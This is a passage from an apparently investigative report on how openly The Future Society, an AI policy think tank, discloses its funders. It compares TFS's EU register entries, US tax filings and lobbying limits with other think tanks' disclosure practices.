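US private foundations list all their grants in their tax returns, and public charities list the US organisations to which they gave more than $5,000. Readers can therefore find some of TFS's donors without its help. But these returns leave out individuals who give directly and foreign companies such as DALHAP, and they don't identify who gave through a donor-advised fund.

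Directories built from these returns also have gaps. Kindora's list of TFS's funders leaves out the Laidir Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, both of which TFS declared as funders for 2023. A donor's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that the donor gave nothing.

### The EU register

Joining the register is formally voluntary. But according to the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, the EU institutions can require it for particular lobbying activities. For example, Commissioners and their closest advisers meet only registered lobbyists.

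TFS registered as an organisation that doesn't represent commercial interests. Organisations in this category must declare their total budget and main types of funding. They must also name each contributor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the budget.

For 2023 the 10% threshold was about €199,000. TFS also named the McGovern Foundation, which gave €155,000, so it disclosed one more donor than it had to.

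The rule worked less well for 2021. TFS named two donors, who together gave about €176,000 of the roughly €540,000 it received in contributions that year. About two thirds of the money therefore came from donors it didn't name. The rule would have allowed this if each of them gave less than about €64,000.

The threshold also rises with TFS's income. In 2024 a donor could have given about $340,000 without TFS having to name them. That year the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Jaan Tallinn give TFS $97,000, which is far below the threshold.

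Organisations supply these figures to the EU Transparency Register themselves, and TFS's entry for 2023 probably contains at least one currency error. Anyone can file a complaint against an organisation that seems to have broken the register's code of conduct, and a complaint can lead to an inquiry.

### TFS's website and events

The Future Society calls itself "independent" on its website. In August 2026, the site's menu linked to its team, board, research and a page called "Support Our Work", but not to a list of funders, its accounts or its annual reports. The overview or support page could still name some donors.

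TFS has published at least one annual report, for 2022. It is unclear whether that report names funders. InfluenceWatch cited it for TFS's projects but took donors' names from other records, which is weak evidence that the report doesn't include a full list of donors.

TFS also has no known policy on gifts from AI companies. None of the five funders it declared for 2023 is known to develop AI, though DALHAP's business is unclear. A policy would still be useful because TFS accepts company sponsorship for the Athens Roundtable and invites AI developers to attend.

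Some possible sponsors are public. The Elliott School (2023), part of George Washington University, reported more than a dozen "co-sponsors" of that year's Athens Roundtable, including two law firms (Paul, Weiss and Arnold & Porter), the World Bank, the OECD, the Greek embassy and the McGovern Foundation. But a press release, *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington* (2023), describes the Elliott School's own institute as a co-host, so "co-sponsor" may not always mean that an organisation paid.

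Speakers at the 2025 event included Vilas Dhar, the McGovern Foundation's president, and Liam Booth-Smith, who works on policy and communications at Anthropic. The Future Society listed no sponsors on its web page about the event and didn't mention there that Dhar's foundation had given it money. There is nothing improper about a donor speaking at a conference, but a short note about the grants would have let readers judge the connection for themselves.

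### Charity Navigator's checks

For fiscal year 2024, Charity Navigator gives TFS a "yes" for its financial statements, audit committee and records policy, but a "no" for publishing its tax form on its own website. That is a small failing, since ProPublica and others host the returns, but it would be easy to fix.

These ratings come from answers that TFS gave in its tax return. They are a useful check on basic administration, but they can't be used to assess TFS's independence, because a charity could pass all of them while taking its whole income from one company with a stake in its advice.

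### Why disclosure matters here

TFS tries to influence legislation and has had access to officials who work on it. In *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024), it urged EU governments and the European Parliament to pass the law. The benefits it listed included the Act's transparency rules, which require developers of general-purpose AI models to publish summaries of their training data.

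TFS declared two full-time posts for this work in the EU register, covering research and interviews as well as advice to officials. LobbyFacts lists seven meetings with senior European Commission staff between August 2022 and June 2024. Two have the same date, official and subject, so there were probably six.

The 2022 meeting was about strategic foresight, or planning for long-term change. The other five were about the AI Act, and three of them took place in the nine weeks before negotiators reached a deal on the Act on 8 December 2023. Four of the five were with one official, Werner Stengg. TFS may have had other meetings, because the Commission didn't routinely publish those with lower-level staff.

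How much TFS spends on this work is not public. Since 20 September 2021, non-commercial organisations have not had to declare a lobbying budget, so the budget TFS declared covers everything it does. Companies and trade associations still report their lobbying costs. In Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, a searchable version of the register, Transparency International EU warns that comparing these costs with total budgets is misleading and calls for the same rules for everyone.

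TFS spent $787,750 on its eleven people abroad in 2024, or about $72,000 each. As a rough estimate, two full-time posts at that rate would cost $143,000, about 7% of its spending. The real figure is probably higher, since the executive director did part of the work.

### The US limit on lobbying

US charities can choose between two lobbying rules. One is vague and says only that lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of what they do. The other sets a spending limit, which depends on how much a charity spends on its charitable purpose:

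- 20% of the first $500,000
- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of anything above that, up to a total limit of $1 million

At most a quarter of the allowance can go on urging the public to contact legislators.

TFS reported a limit of $206,795 for 2024, which means it chose the second rule. To get that limit ($100,000 + $75,000 + 10% of $317,950), it must have applied the percentages to about $1.32 million of spending. That is 68% of its total expenses and matches Kindora's figure for its programme costs, once a misplaced decimal point is corrected. TFS seems to have left out its administrative costs, which generally count towards the calculation. If so, its true limit could have been as high as $246,000.

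It reported using $333 of its US allowance in 2023 and none in 2024. Both figures are plausible given its meetings with the Commission. The two meetings in 2024 were about carrying out the AI Act, which doesn't normally count towards the allowance. The three in 2023 took place while the Act was still being negotiated. At Nicolas Moës's salary that year, $333 would have paid for about seven hours of his time, enough for three video calls and some preparation.

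TFS's public appeal of January 2024 is harder to reconcile with a figure of zero. It supported a specific bill, and the US tax authority has treated foreign laws as "legislation" since 1973. A web post that doesn't ask readers to contact legislators may fall outside the definition, though sending the same text to legislators would probably count. Either way, the cost would have been trivial compared with the limit.

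### What other think tanks publish

Open Future, a Dutch foundation that works on digital policy, is a good example of fuller disclosure. Its *Transparency* page gives the amount and date of each grant and usually its purpose, down to a $15,000 grant from the New America Foundation. The page also shows that a €480,000 grant in 2025 came from AI Collaborative through an intermediary, CAF America. Open Future also published its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), which it had originally written for its funders.

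The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, discloses even smaller contributions. Its *Contributions to projects above 3000 € in 2024* gives exact amounts, starting with €3,114 from the Talos Network. The threshold above which TFS had to name its donors in 2023 was more than sixty times as high.

Friends of Europe, also in Brussels, groups its donors into bands. Its *List of organisations that contributed to the revenues* puts both Google and China's mission to the EU in the band from €101,000 to €250,000 for 2025. The list leaves out membership fees, but Friends of Europe's policy is to name the "ultimate funder" even when the money arrives through someone else. If TFS did the same, it would name the account holder behind its money from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, provided it knows who that is, since some donors stay anonymous even to the charities they support.

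Two other organisations publish rules on funding or conflicts of interest as well as their funders' names. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, says in its *Funding principles* that it refuses money from political parties and doesn't accept governments or companies as its primary funders. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose work is closer to TFS's, reports on its conflicts of interest page that most of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy. The page also asks people with significant conflicts to stay out of the decisions concerned. GovAI wrote it partly because the chair of its advisory board worked at DeepMind. TFS had a similar overlap when its chair also ran a company that tests AI models.

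These five are unusually open in at least some respects, so they show what TFS could do, but not what is normal.

### Can donors steer the advice?

Critics of think tank funding argue that an organisation can't be fully independent of the people who pay for it. The Good Lobby (2025), a group that campaigns for fairer lobbying, makes this case by citing an investigation in which the news site Follow the Money found that at least €115 million of about €350 million in think tank funding came from American sources. The group is concerned that US companies and philanthropists could use this money to influence EU rules, including those on technology.

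The total needs careful interpretation, partly because the largest recipients included the Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council, which are based in Washington and would be expected to have American donors. Google, Microsoft and Meta together gave a little over €7 million in 2023, about 2% of the total. Most of the American money therefore came from other donors, and a foundation's interests may be quite different from a technology company's.

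TFS is also a US charity that works on EU law. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the McGovern Foundation, all American, supplied about 45% of its declared income in 2023. If American funding is a problem in itself, TFS clearly has that problem.

Reliance on a few funders is a separate worry. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) reviewed the finances of the groups it supports and found that they relied heavily on three foundations (Open Society, Bosch and Luminate). Several groups were concerned about strategy discussions then under way at some of their funders. A foundation can affect a group's work without asking for changes to a report, because if it moves its money to another topic, the group must follow or find a new donor.

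A grant can leave the recipient in full control of what it writes, and this applies to some of TFS's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed the grants from the Future of Life Institute in 2023 and from Tallinn in 2025 as general support. TFS's reserves, which covered nearly two years of spending at the end of 2024, should also make it easier to turn down a grant with unwelcome conditions.

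However, editorial control doesn't affect which groups donors choose to fund. Donors choose groups whose views they already like, and the money lets those groups hire more people and attend more meetings. Officials will then hear more from the side with richer supporters, even if everyone involved is sincere.

TFS's history could fit either view. In its register entry, TFS dated its focus on advanced AI systems to 2023, the year after its contributions almost tripled. Donors worried about advanced AI may have encouraged the change. But Tallinn's support went back to 2020, and many policy groups turned to the subject after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A dated list of TFS's grants and their purposes would help show whether the money came before or after the change in focus.

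There is no known published criticism of TFS's funding in particular. InfluenceWatch, published by the conservative Capital Research Center, often criticizes nonprofits and their donors, but its profile of TFS lists several funders without objecting to any of them.
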